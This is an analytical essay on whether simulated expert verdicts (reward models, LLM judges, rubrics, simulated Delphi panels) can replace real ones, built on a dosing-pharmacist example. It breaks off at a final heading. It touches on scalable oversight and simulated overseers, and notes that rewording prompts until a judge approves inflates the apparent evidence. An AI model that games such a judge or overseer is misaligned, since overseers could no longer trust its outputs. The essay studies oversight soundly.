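# Can a simulated expert judgement do the work of a real one?

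## What is a simulated expert judgement, and where does it replace a real one?

A simulated expert judgement, or *simulated verdict*, is a model's prediction of what an expert would say about a case that no expert has judged. The model is called a *simulator*, and the person it stands in for is the *absent expert*. A *real verdict* is a judgement that an identified expert gave on the case in question. Developers of AI systems use simulated verdicts because training and testing a system produce far more answers than experts have time to read, and because some answers concern matters on which no suitable expert exists. Psychologists have a related dispute about using language models to replace human participants, who, unlike experts, do not have to be right about anything. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) treats this dispute as a problem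 of representation and opacity.

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses an AI system that recommends doses. Before the ward gives a drug, a pharmacist checks the recommendation against the patient's kidney function, weight, allergies and other medicines. Over four years she has checked 12,000 recommendations, approving 10,500 and changing the dose in the other 1,500. While she is away between ten at night and six in the morning, the AI makes another 100 recommendations, which the hospital checks with a model trained on her past decisions. One night the AI recommends an antibiotic every 12 hours for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The model outputs a rejection and a prediction that the pharmacist, who has not seen this case, would have given the drug every 24 hours.

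### Preference models

One common simulator is a *preference model*, also called a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons or ratings to score new outputs as those people would. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In the pharmacy, each of the 1,500 replacements amounts to such a comparison, because the pharmacist preferred her own dose to the AI's for the same patient.

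To get from pairs to scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a single number, r, and the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If the pharmacist's dose scores 2.0 and the AI's dose 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives the pharmacist's dose about an 82% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. The model changes a good deal when it ranks a pair the wrong way round, and hardly at all when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. It is typically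 a language model whose word-producing layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Each training pair compares two doses for the same patient, so adding 10 to the scores of all of one patient's doses and none of another's also changes nothing. The comparisons therefore don't justify reading a high score as "safe" or a low one as "dangerous". *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a reward model is a proxy, and that developers should test it on comparisons not used in training instead of reading its raw score as an absolute value. The hospital needs a cut-off between approval and rejection, and would have to find it outside the 1,500 pairs, for instance in the 10,500 recommendations that the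 pharmacist let stand.

In training, the score serves as a reward. The system produces answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline at the chip company NVIDIA in unusual detail. The team trained a preference model with 72 billion parameters on 82,000 pairs, then had the system in training write eight answers to each prompt. Their algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's spread. The subtraction removes any arbitrary constant attached to a prompt, so a constant that would make the score unfit to certify safety does not affect its use as a reward.

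About 46,000 of the pairs used to train that preference model come from two public collections of annotated answers. The team made others by giving a stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the question and labelling its answer as worse than a weaker model's answer to the real question. Nobody had to compare the two answers, because the label followed from how the team had made them. A model of human preference can therefore be trained partly on preferences that no human expressed. Wang and colleagues also kept mathematics and competitive programming out of this stage, because rules and test runs can check such answers more reliably. When they left the mathematics prompts in, performance on a competition mathematics benchmark fell by 2%.

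### Prompted judges and rubrics

A developer can also skip the comparisons and instruct a general language model to judge as an experienced hospital pharmacist would. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) assembles 38 reusable expert-role prompts in medicine, law, finance and three other fields, though they are meant for answering questions, not judging answers. The prompts set a specialist framing, professional terminology and a communication style, but include no worked cases. Such a prompt could make a verdict sound like a pharmacist's without containing any information about how this particular pharmacist decides.

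A prompted judge usually follows a short procedure. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models a question and two answers, and each model returned "A", "B" or "tie" with its reasoning. Some prompts asked only for this, while others first asked for step-by-step analysis or for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Even when a model gave scores, it output its verdict separately and Soumik did not compute the verdict from them, so the scores did not necessarily determine the verdict.

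A *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, constrains the judge further. For the dosing AI, the criteria might be that the dose fits the patient's kidney function, takes account of recorded allergies and doesn't clash with another drug. The expert writes the list and the language model applies it. *Autorubric* (2026) uses this arrangement for training, on 402 prompts with an average of about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated. A small Google model applies the criteria, and the resulting score is the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model also writes the list, with 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine or science. It works from a reference answer to approximate an expert's grounding.

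DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses this approach in a large production model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar preference models for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained judges its own answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek considers it an advantage that the method needs only a small set of human annotations, but this also means that very little of the judge's behaviour comes from people's verdicts on particular cases.

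Even a good rubric leaves room for judgement in applying it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, compares GPT-5.1 with a judge that the benchmark's developers had aligned with physicians' decisions. Both used the same clinical criteria, but GPT-5.1 marked fewer of them as met for all 11 models. Experts who help write criteria face the same difficulty. In an ethnographic study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), one expert described adding a few descriptors to a criterion, then checking how the ratings changed, to find out whether the model was interpreting the material as an expert would. Most of the experts in the study were confident that a language model could not replicate the full scope of their work. This is an opinion about their own profession, not a measurement, but they had seen first-hand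 how much of a judgement can be written down as criteria.

### Why the expert is absent

Some experts are available but too expensive to consult every time, such as the pharmacist, whom the hospital could phone 100 times a night. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team then trained an automated grader to make such comparisons in the experts' style. It is faster and cheaper, but its agreement with the experts was five percentage points lower than their agreement with one another, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute. Evaluating answers to the 413 questions in *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, took more than 4,000 hours of human work, or nearly ten hours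 a question. The language-model judge in *Autorubric* cost about $12 for a training run of 50 steps. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the size of the gap largely explains why developers simulate experts. Where cost is the only obstacle, they can still buy some real verdicts and compare them with the simulator's, which is called an *audit*.

Other experts can answer only after the decision has been made. Gaunt reported in *Medication Errors* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, 2012) that inpatient pharmacy services in American hospitals ran for an average of 16 hours a day, so patients in some hospitals received drugs before a pharmacist had reviewed the orders. The fictional pharmacist can review the night's charts at six in the morning. Her verdicts will improve the simulator for the next night, but they will come too late to change the doses already given.

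Researchers sometimes delay the expert's judgement on purpose. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable work from a model that is more capable than they are at the task. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written. Experts judge how far the attempt succeeded only at the end of each cycle. The delay puts the non-experts in a position similar to that of people supervising a system no expert can check, while the experimenters can still find out what went wrong.

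Other verdicts can never be obtained, and the reasons differ in an important way. The pharmacist may die, leaving 12,000 decisions behind her. The hospital may want an idealised verdict, the one she would reach with a month to think and every relevant trial in front of her, conditions she will never have. Or the AI may recommend a combination of drugs whose effects no human understands. Bowman and colleagues have this last situation in mind when they hope for techniques that give sound oversight even where AI systems outperform the best experts.

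None of these cases can be audited. A simulator's *fidelity* is how often its verdict matches the one the expert would give. For the dead pharmacist, this at least concerns a particular person with a long record. For the idealised pharmacist, fidelity depends on how we define the ideal, such as whether the pharmacist has a month or a year to think. For the drug combination, there is no expert to match until someone specifies an imaginary one.

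### What a real verdict does

When the pharmacist rejects a dose, she does three jobs at once, and people seldom need to tell them apart because one person does them all.

Her rejection is *evidence* about the patient: she is usually right, so it makes it more likely that the dose is wrong. A simulated rejection can be evidence too, but the simulator's fidelity differs from its *accuracy*, which is how often a verdict, real or simulated, is right about the case. Suppose the simulator would match her on 92 of the night's 100 approve-or-reject decisions, and she would be right on 95. The simulator would be right on 87 if all eight disagreements fell on cases she would have got right. It would be right on 97 if they included all five of her mistakes, so a simulator can in principle be more accurate than the expert it imitates.

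Her verdict is also a *standard* for training. If the hospital trains the dosing AI on her decisions, a dose counts as good if she would choose it. Part of that standard may not be medical fact. Given two equally safe schedules, she may prefer the one with fewer night doses because the night ward is short of nurses, while another pharmacist might accept either. On a choice like this, the simulator needs to match her judgement, and a more expert judge who doesn't know the ward would be a worse guide.

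The pharmacist's approval is also an *authorisation*, because it changes what the nurse may do. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* notes that inspectors of American hospitals expect a pharmacist to review medication orders in advance, with few exceptions, such as when waiting could harm a critically ill patient. Where such a rule holds, even a correct prediction that the pharmacist would approve does not release the drug, whereas her actual approval does, even if it is mistaken.

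In a study of real prescriptions, a language model was more accurate than the junior pharmacists it advised, but the pharmacists kept the authority to decide. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, gave two junior pharmacists 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital to review with and without the model's alerts. The model gave its own review rather than predicting a particular pharmacist's. Measured against a consensus of senior colleagues, the unaided juniors were right on 82.6% of prescriptions and the model alone on 93%. The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, while the unaided juniors caught 34. The prompt nevertheless defined the model as an advisory tool and not a decision-maker, and only the pharmacist could accept or dismiss an alert. The pharmacist's authority in that hospital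 did not depend on who scored higher. The figures do not show that the model reviews prescriptions better than pharmacists in general, because the juniors had only one or two years of experience and the sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions. Pharmacists working with the alerts reached 97.2%, better than either alone, which is a practical reason for leaving the decision with them.

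A hospital could of course change its rules and let the simulator's output release or block a dose at night. The simulator would then be a *simulated overseer*, meaning a simulator whose verdicts decide what a system is rewarded for or permitted to do. Its authority would come from the hospital's rule, and its bad approvals would release drugs just as its good ones did. (Some researchers have proposed going further, with "approval-directed" agents that choose each action by their own estimate of the overseer's approval.)

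So a simulator that does one job well may do another badly. Suppose during training the dosing AI proposes two doses for the patient with failing kidneys, one at twice the safe amount and one at four times. The simulator scores the double dose higher, as the pharmacist would if she had to choose between them, and the reward moves the AI toward safer doses. But the higher score isn't evidence that the double dose is safe, and a night-time rule that released the highest-scoring dose would send it to the ward.

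## As evidence, does it matter that the expert never actually spoke?

An authorisation has to come from somebody entitled to give it, but a reason to believe that a dose is wrong can come from anywhere, including a laboratory result or a textbook. A simulated verdict therefore has the best chance of replacing a real one when it is used as evidence. Philosophers have debated a closely related question about disagreement. If you should lose some confidence when a competent person rejects your view, should you also lose some when a competent person *would* have rejected it, but nobody asked her?

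### Disagreements that never happened

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) considers *epistemic peers*, people who know the same evidence about a question and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free of bias. Many philosophers think you should lose confidence when a peer rejects your view. Kelly thinks you may keep it if you have in fact weighed the evidence correctly. He argues partly that whether anyone actually disagrees can be an accident with no bearing on the truth. Suppose a tyrant kills everyone who would have dissented from some claim. The survivors all agree, but their agreement gives them no new reason to believe the claim, and the dissent they never heard should trouble them as much as actual dissent would.

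Kelly argues that a possible dissenter matters only as far as she could have good reasons, since an irrational person could reject anything, and that only the reasons should then affect our view. His example is Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to take one box or two when a good predictor of your choice has already filled them. He imagines a world with exactly our arguments in which, by chance, everyone who has studied the puzzle favours taking one box. He thinks a student who has read all the arguments should hold the same view in that world as in ours. For Kelly, disagreement adds nothing once you have the reasons, whether it is actual or only possible.

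Unlike that student, the nurse on the night ward can't weigh the arguments for and against a dose in kidney failure. Kelly accepts that people should defer to someone who has more evidence or judges it better, so his conclusion that verdicts are superfluous doesn't apply to her. His point about accidents still applies, because the end of the pharmacist's shift has no bearing on whether the dose is right.

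In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), Nathan Ballantyne argues that we may have to abandon some of our philosophical views once we consider the colleagues we might have had. Pigliucci's *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (2012) describes a talk where Ballantyne presented the argument. Many potential philosophers chose other professions, and some philosophers died young. If a group of them who shared your methods had examined your best arguments, Ballantyne argued, they would very likely have found a *defeater*, a reason to give up your conclusion. He replied "be imaginative" in his handout to the objection that they might have found nothing.

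The missing philosophers might also cancel out, with some finding objections and others finding answers. Ballantyne's later book, *Knowing Our Limits*, argues that you would then be reasonably unsure which side was right, which is already a loss of confidence, according to Fantl's (2020) review. Fantl replies that your total evidence can justify believing that an objection fails even if you can't find the flaw. For example, someone shown a trick proof that 2 = 1 knows that it contains a mistake before finding the division by zero. Pigliucci objected that the missing philosophers don't exist, that we have no access to their arguments, and that all we can do is answer the objections that real people make.

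Pigliucci's complaint about access is the one a simulator would change, because a simulator gives a specific verdict on a specific case. Ballantyne, by contrast, has to imagine what his missing philosophers would have found, and he doesn't know how many would have found nothing.

### Barnett and Li on how we come by a verdict

In *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, Barnett and Li explain why some possible disagreements count and others don't. They write for conciliationists, who hold that you should move towards the view of a peer who disagrees with you. Conciliationists want to say that the tyrant's survivors should lose confidence, but that you need not lose any merely because a peer *could* have disagreed, since a peer could have disagreed with almost everything you believe.

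Barnett and Li compare thinkers to coins in a warehouse. Each coin has a claim on one side and its denial on the other, and is weighted towards whichever is true. You can flip each coin only once, but you can find out the truth by flipping many. Suppose a tyrant vaporises every coin that is about to land on the denial, so you see only coins that land on the claim. If you know what he is doing, you should count the vaporised coins as if they had landed, because ignoring them would give you a biased sample. But if you merely reflect that an unflipped coin could land on the denial, you learn nothing about how it is weighted.

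Under their rule, a way of selecting opinions is good to the extent that a selected opinion is about as likely to be a "yes" as an arbitrary peer's. "Someone could have disagreed" fails this test because you found the imagined opinion by looking for the opposite of your own.

The rule also disqualifies some real opinions. Suppose you and a million peers take a mathematics test, each with a 90% success rate on such problems, and you ask the teacher whether anyone's answer to question 17 differs from yours. She hands you a list of 100 names. This list gives you no reason to worry, because about 100,000 people would get the question wrong even if you got it right, and the teacher could always find 100 of them. You would have a reason to worry if you had asked only the person at the next desk and that person had disagreed.

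The hospital should therefore care how a simulated verdict reached it. One run of the simulator, with instructions fixed in advance, passes Barnett and Li's test. Suppose instead that an engineer rewords the instructions until the simulator approves the dose. If the simulator approves 22% of unsound doses under each wording, and its errors are independent across wordings, ten wordings will produce at least one approval for 92% of unsound doses. Reporting only that approval would be like handing over the teacher's list.

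The lesson I would draw for simulators is that a hypothetical verdict known for certain weighs as much as a real one.

Suppose the pharmacist rejects a dose in writing and her note burns before anyone reads it, but an infallible device reports what she wrote. Now suppose instead that she fell ill before writing anything, and an equally infallible device reports what she would have written. The ward has the same reason to withhold the drug in both cases.

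One objection is that a real review can uncover facts as well as reveal an opinion. The pharmacist may phone the ward and learn that the patient's recorded weight is wrong. An infallible report of what she would have said would have to account for that call, so the device would need to know the patient's true weight as well as the pharmacist's habits. A model built only from her past decisions can't supply that weight. The objection shows why it is so hard to be certain what she would have said, but it doesn't show that a verdict is weaker evidence because it is hypothetical.

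Real verdicts also reach people imperfectly, as when a nurse misreads a hurried note. As evidence, then, real and simulated verdicts differ in how we know what the expert thinks, and usually in how well we know it.

### What the loss of certainty costs

Take a harder class of recommendations than the ward's usual ones, doses above the normal maximum, of which only 20% are sound. The pharmacist is right about 90% of them, whether the dose is sound or not. The simulator matches her 85% of the time, and is no more likely to depart from her when she is wrong than when she is right. It is right when it matches a correct verdict or departs from a mistaken one:

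0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

Before review, a dose has a 20% chance of being sound, or odds of 0.25. The pharmacist approves 90% of sound doses and 10% of unsound ones, so her approval multiplies the odds by 9, to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. The simulator approves 78% of sound doses and 22% of unsound ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by only about 3.5. That raises the probability to 47%, which leaves the dose slightly more likely to be unsound than sound.

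If a nurse misread 2% of the pharmacist's notes, the nurse's readings would be right 88.4% of the time by the same formula. With 100% fidelity, the simulator would be right 90% of the time, and its approval would be just as strong as evidence as the pharmacist's.

The 78% figure assumes that the simulator's disagreements with the expert are unrelated to her mistakes. Without that assumption, 85% agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 75% to 95%. The simulator disagrees with her in about 15 cases out of 100. If she was right in all 15, it is right in only about 75 of the 100 cases. If ten of the disagreements correct her ten mistakes, it is right in about 95.

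An approval from the 75% simulator raises the probability that a dose is sound to 43%, and one from the 95% simulator raises it to 83%, if each simulator's errors fall evenly on sound and unsound doses. Uneven errors widen the range further. Of 100 such doses, the pharmacist approves 18 of the 20 sound ones and 8 of the 80 unsound ones. Suppose one simulator disagrees with her only by rejecting 15 of the sound doses she approves. It would approve 3 sound doses and 8 unsound ones, so its approval would mean a 27% chance of soundness. Another might disagree only by rejecting all 8 of the unsound doses she approves and 7 of the sound ones, and every dose it approved would then be sound. Both simulators agree with her on 85% of doses, so the agreement rate can't distinguish them.

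A theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, states what the independence assumption guarantees. Let T be whether the dose is sound, V the expert's verdict and S the simulated one. If S is independent of T once V is fixed, then

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; V)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Before any verdict, the uncertainty about one of these doses is 0.72 bits. The pharmacist's verdict removes 0.36 bits on average and the simulator's 0.16. No cleverer processing of her verdict could carry more information about the dose than the verdict itself.

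The condition requires that the simulator have no connection with the truth except through what the expert would say. In practice, a simulator has the patient's chart, and if it is a language model, it was probably also trained on a good deal of pharmacology. It may therefore detect a drug interaction that she would miss, in which case her accuracy no longer limits its own.

### When the simulator knows more than the expert

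This creates a dilemma between fidelity and accuracy. If the simulator's only merit is that it predicts the pharmacist, the hospital can rely on her record, but the simulator will be less accurate than she is unless it predicts her perfectly. If the simulator also draws on other knowledge, it may be more accurate than she is, but her record gives no reason to trust it where its answer differs from the one she would have given.

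Under the independence assumption, the pharmacist is right in 90% of the cases where she and the simulator disagree, so the hospital should side with her. But the simulator with 95% accuracy is right in ten of its 15 disagreements with her, so in those cases the hospital should side with the simulator. Training this simulator to match her perfectly would lower its accuracy from 95% to 90%.

Barnett and Li allow in a footnote that a sample of "super-coins", weighted more heavily towards the truth than yours, would also be evidence, but not as peer disagreement. A simulator that is more accurate than the expert it simulates is like a super-coin. It can be excellent evidence about the dose, but the hospital needs to know how often the simulator itself has been right, judging by outcomes or by some better judge. Researchers tested the prescription-review model in the Chinese hospital this way,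 by comparing it with a consensus of senior pharmacists, and nobody had to believe that it reasoned like any of them.

Developers can't resolve the dilemma by reporting fidelity and accuracy as one score, because the two measures support different claims. If a model agrees with pharmacists 85% of the time, that supports a claim that it can predict their judgements. A claim that the model catches errors pharmacists miss is about the model's own expertise, so it needs different evidence.

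It is also hard to know whether a simulator that matches the expert on past cases will match her on new ones. Researchers who simulate human participants in psychology face the same problem. Flórez Sánchez says that those inclined to trust the models should test whether the behaviour matches in more complex patterns, while sceptics should look for parallels between the internal workings of the models and those of the human mind. Matching behaviour is much easier to check, and it is enough for cases like those already tested. But for a drug that the pharmacist has never handled, the hospital would want some reason to think that the simulator reaches her verdicts for reasons like hers.

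### When there is no single verdict to predict

Fidelity presupposes that there is something the expert would say. In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hajek asks whether there is an exact number of heads that a coin would land if tossed 1,000 times. The most likely number for a fair coin is 500, but its probability is only about 2.5%, and nothing about an untossed coin seems to determine which number it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes how we can know about unrealised possibilities from what, if anything, grounds them. We may be unable to find out what the pharmacist would say, or there may be nothing definite to find out.

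Some of the vagueness comes from the question. The pharmacist might approve a dose if she had 30 seconds and reject it if she had ten minutes. She might say "yes" when asked whether it is acceptable and "no" when asked whether she would choose it. A developer can deal with this by specifying the conditions, such as a particular form, a particular set of data and five minutes to decide. But the developer is then choosing the conditions, and different ones could reverse the verdict.

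Specifying the conditions doesn't remove day-to-day inconsistency. Suppose one recommendation in five is borderline, and she would approve each borderline dose on 70% of mornings and reject it on the other 30%. A simulator's best strategy on those cases is to always predict approval, which will match her 70% of the time. Its overall fidelity therefore can't exceed 94%, even if it predicts her perfectly on everything else. A simulator that imitated her inconsistency by approving borderline doses at random 70% of the time would match her on only 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

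Barnett and Li's account can accommodate such an expert because they already treat a thinker as having a probability of arriving at each belief. On their view, a verdict is one draw from those probabilities, like one flip of a weighted coin. A simulator could therefore report "70% approve" instead of choosing an answer. If that figure were right, the ward would learn at least as much about the dose from it as from phoning the pharmacist, since the call would yield only one draw. In practice, nobody can ask her about the same patient 100 times and get independent answers, so the figure is an estimate from similar cases and may be wrong.

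### New evidence, or evidence about evidence?

The simulator has not examined the patient. Its output is based on the chart, the pharmacist's old decisions and whatever else went into its training, so it may seem odd to say that this output adds to the evidence. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn raise the same doubt about archaeology, where a system called IberianVoxel reconstructs broken Iberian pots as three-dimensional models. They imagine a more advanced version, AlphaPot, which has performed well on broken pots whose original shape is known. Researchers then give it a pot with crucial pieces missing. Is the completed shape evidence of where the pot came from, or only a hypothesis that still needs evidence?

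Sceptics about computer simulation would call a simulated expert judgement a hypothesis. In their view, a simulation only works out the consequences of what its makers put in, so an ideal reasoner with the same inputs would learn nothing from it. Khosrowi and Finn first reply, following the philosopher Wendy Parker, that a simulation can provide *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. It can give new knowledge to someone who can't get at that other evidence or doesn't know enough to interpret it.

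The night nurse hasn't read the pharmacist's 12,000 decisions, and she may not know what the kidney results on the chart imply for this antibiotic. So if a well-tested simulator rejects the dose, she learns that the chart and the record probably contain a reason against it.

Khosrowi and Finn also explore a bolder claim, that generative systems may produce *de novo synthetic evidence* comparable with an expert's judgement. Climate modellers build their simulations from equations they already accept, but nobody has equations for the style of Iberian pottery, so a generative system has to find the patterns itself. Its output may be new to anyone who couldn't have drawn those patterns from the same data. They consider the objection that the information was in the training data all along. Such output would still need analysis and interpretation, like any other evidence, and they don't claim that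 historians should end an inquiry with it.

For a simulated verdict, the dispute matters less than it first appears. Both sides can agree that the output may inform a nurse who can't draw the inference herself, and that it contains nothing about the patient that wasn't in the inputs. The practical problem is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor already doubts the dose because of the patient's kidney results. Learning that the simulator rejected it because of those same results should not make her much more doubtful.

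### Panels of simulators

Double counting gets worse when developers ask several models and count the votes, because language models don't err independently. The appeal of a panel comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, which states that if voters are each right more often than not and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

A standard formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose n judges are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single judge. For independent judges it would be 1/n times. The panel's average is therefore as steady as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

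effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Shared errors can make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, 20% of the doses are sound. Suppose five simulators, each right 78% of the time, all approve a dose. If they erred independently, their approvals would raise the probability that it is sound to 99%. But suppose that in 60% of cases something they share, such as a common gap in their training data, makes them all give the same verdict, and that they err independently in the rest. Their errors then correlate at 0.6, and the five approvals raise the probability to only 52%. A single simulator's approval would raise it to 47%, and the pharmacist's own approval would raise it to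 69%.

Several groups have measured these correlations in the past year. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so an error means a model failed to predict what most of them said. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent errors would give.

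*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Its main panel had five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. Another panel had three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products sold online, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The last effective number below comes from applying the formula to that study's correlation.

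| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Choosing models from different companies reduces the correlation less than one might hope. In *SynthAVE*, it was 0.53 within a model family and still 0.34 across families. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same between companies as within one.

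Better models also seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern among hundreds of models, and Hossain and colleagues found it again in 2026 but could not identify the cause. Wrong labels might account for some of it, because good judges will all be marked wrong on an item whose official answer is mistaken. If 3% of the labels were wrong, judges scoring 92% with otherwise independent errors would show a correlation of about 0.3, well short of the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. Mislabelling on this scale would therefore not explain the whole effect.

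A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number measures lost independence and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Their three leading models counted as only 1.4 judges, but the majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 leading and small models counted as 3.8 judges but was right less often, 91.5% of the time, because the extra independence came from weaker judges. In *SynthAVE* the panel beat every member, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) a majority of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Whether a panel helps depends on which models it includes and which mistakes they share, and Hossain and colleagues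 recommend checking this with a small set of trusted labels.

A panel that simulates one expert is also limited by that expert's accuracy. Suppose the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, and five simulators each match her 85% of the time, with departures from her that are independent of one another and of the truth. Their majority will match her 97% of the time and be right about 88% of the time, up from 78% for one simulator. Adding more simulators brings the panel's accuracy closer to 90% but not above it, because the majority vote corrects the simulators' errors in predicting her judgement, not her own mistakes. A second pharmacist might catch some of those mistakes.

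## How closely do simulated experts match real ones?

The 85% match between the pharmacist and her simulator was an assumption of the example. To measure fidelity, researchers need cases that real experts have judged, and they have to withhold the experts' answers from the simulator. Such tests are scarce because experts' time is expensive, which is also why developers simulate them. Some of the most detailed tests concern how much more damage criminals will do with the help of AI, which the experts themselves can't look up.

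### How a simulated panel works

Risk assessors ask experts how likely a ransomware attack on a regional hospital is to succeed, because nobody can run an experiment to find out. Many use the *Delphi method*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert independently writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of both, and the experts revise their estimates. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

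*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gave every role in the Delphi procedure to a language model. Its panel for cybercrime questions has five members: a defender of company networks, a specialist in taking malware apart, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five are the same model, each given a different description of who it is. Each reads the same briefing and gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. A mediator, also a model, then reports the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for going higher or lower, without naming who made them, and the panellists revise their estimates. With GPT-5.1, a study of ten quantities in ransomware attacks took 11 minutes and cost $11.

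The personas don't describe anyone in particular, so there is no single expert whose verdict they should match. The nearest thing to fidelity is their agreement with a panel of real specialists who answered the same questions.

### A test with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on numbers they could check. They used three benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which measure how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in real software. They hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing score.

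For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average score of the other agents would have been off by 12 to 20. Two open-weight models did about as well, but a third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench. Memory doesn't seem to explain the result, because when Lorenz and Fritz asked the two leading models to recall the Cybench scores with no other information, the models' errors were about three to four times as large.

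When the researchers repeated the test without naming the agents or benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 within BountyBench's task types, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the lost accuracy, while naming the benchmark barely helped.

The negative figures are less alarming than they look, because simple arithmetic explains them. A panel with no useful information about the hidden agent will guess near the average of the scores it can see, and that average is lower when the hidden score is higher. For example, if 20 agents average 30%, the other 19 average 28.4% when the hidden agent scored 60%, and 31.1% when it scored 10%.

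A reliable estimator should get worse when it loses relevant evidence, so the panel passed this test. The result also indicates that the panel was relying on other models' scores. One panellist placed GPT-4o below two Claude models and above OpenAI's o3-mini, then picked a number between their scores. This is a sensible way to fill one gap in a ranking of well-known products, but it depends on the rest of the ranking being known.

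The highest correlations are also partly due to large differences in difficulty between types of task. BountyBench has three types, and agents find it much harder to detect a flaw than to patch one. The best scores were 12.5% for detection and 90% for patching. Predicting only the average for each type would give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panel's correlation averaged 0.71, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 over the whole benchmark. This part of the study also did not test the Delphi procedure, because Lorenz and Fritz averaged five first-round answers and held no discussion.

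Predicting a benchmark score is a different task from judging an unobservable risk, because the score exists and the panel sees up to 22 others like it. A panel estimating how many more criminals will attempt ransomware once AI can solve a certain puzzle gets a baseline figure and a description of the puzzle, but no known figures from similar cases. Lorenz and Fritz hold that a panel that fails on the benchmarks should not be trusted, while one that passes may still be wrong about the risk. The correlations measure how accurately panels perform a substitute task and don't show how closely they match any expert.

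### Agreement with human panels

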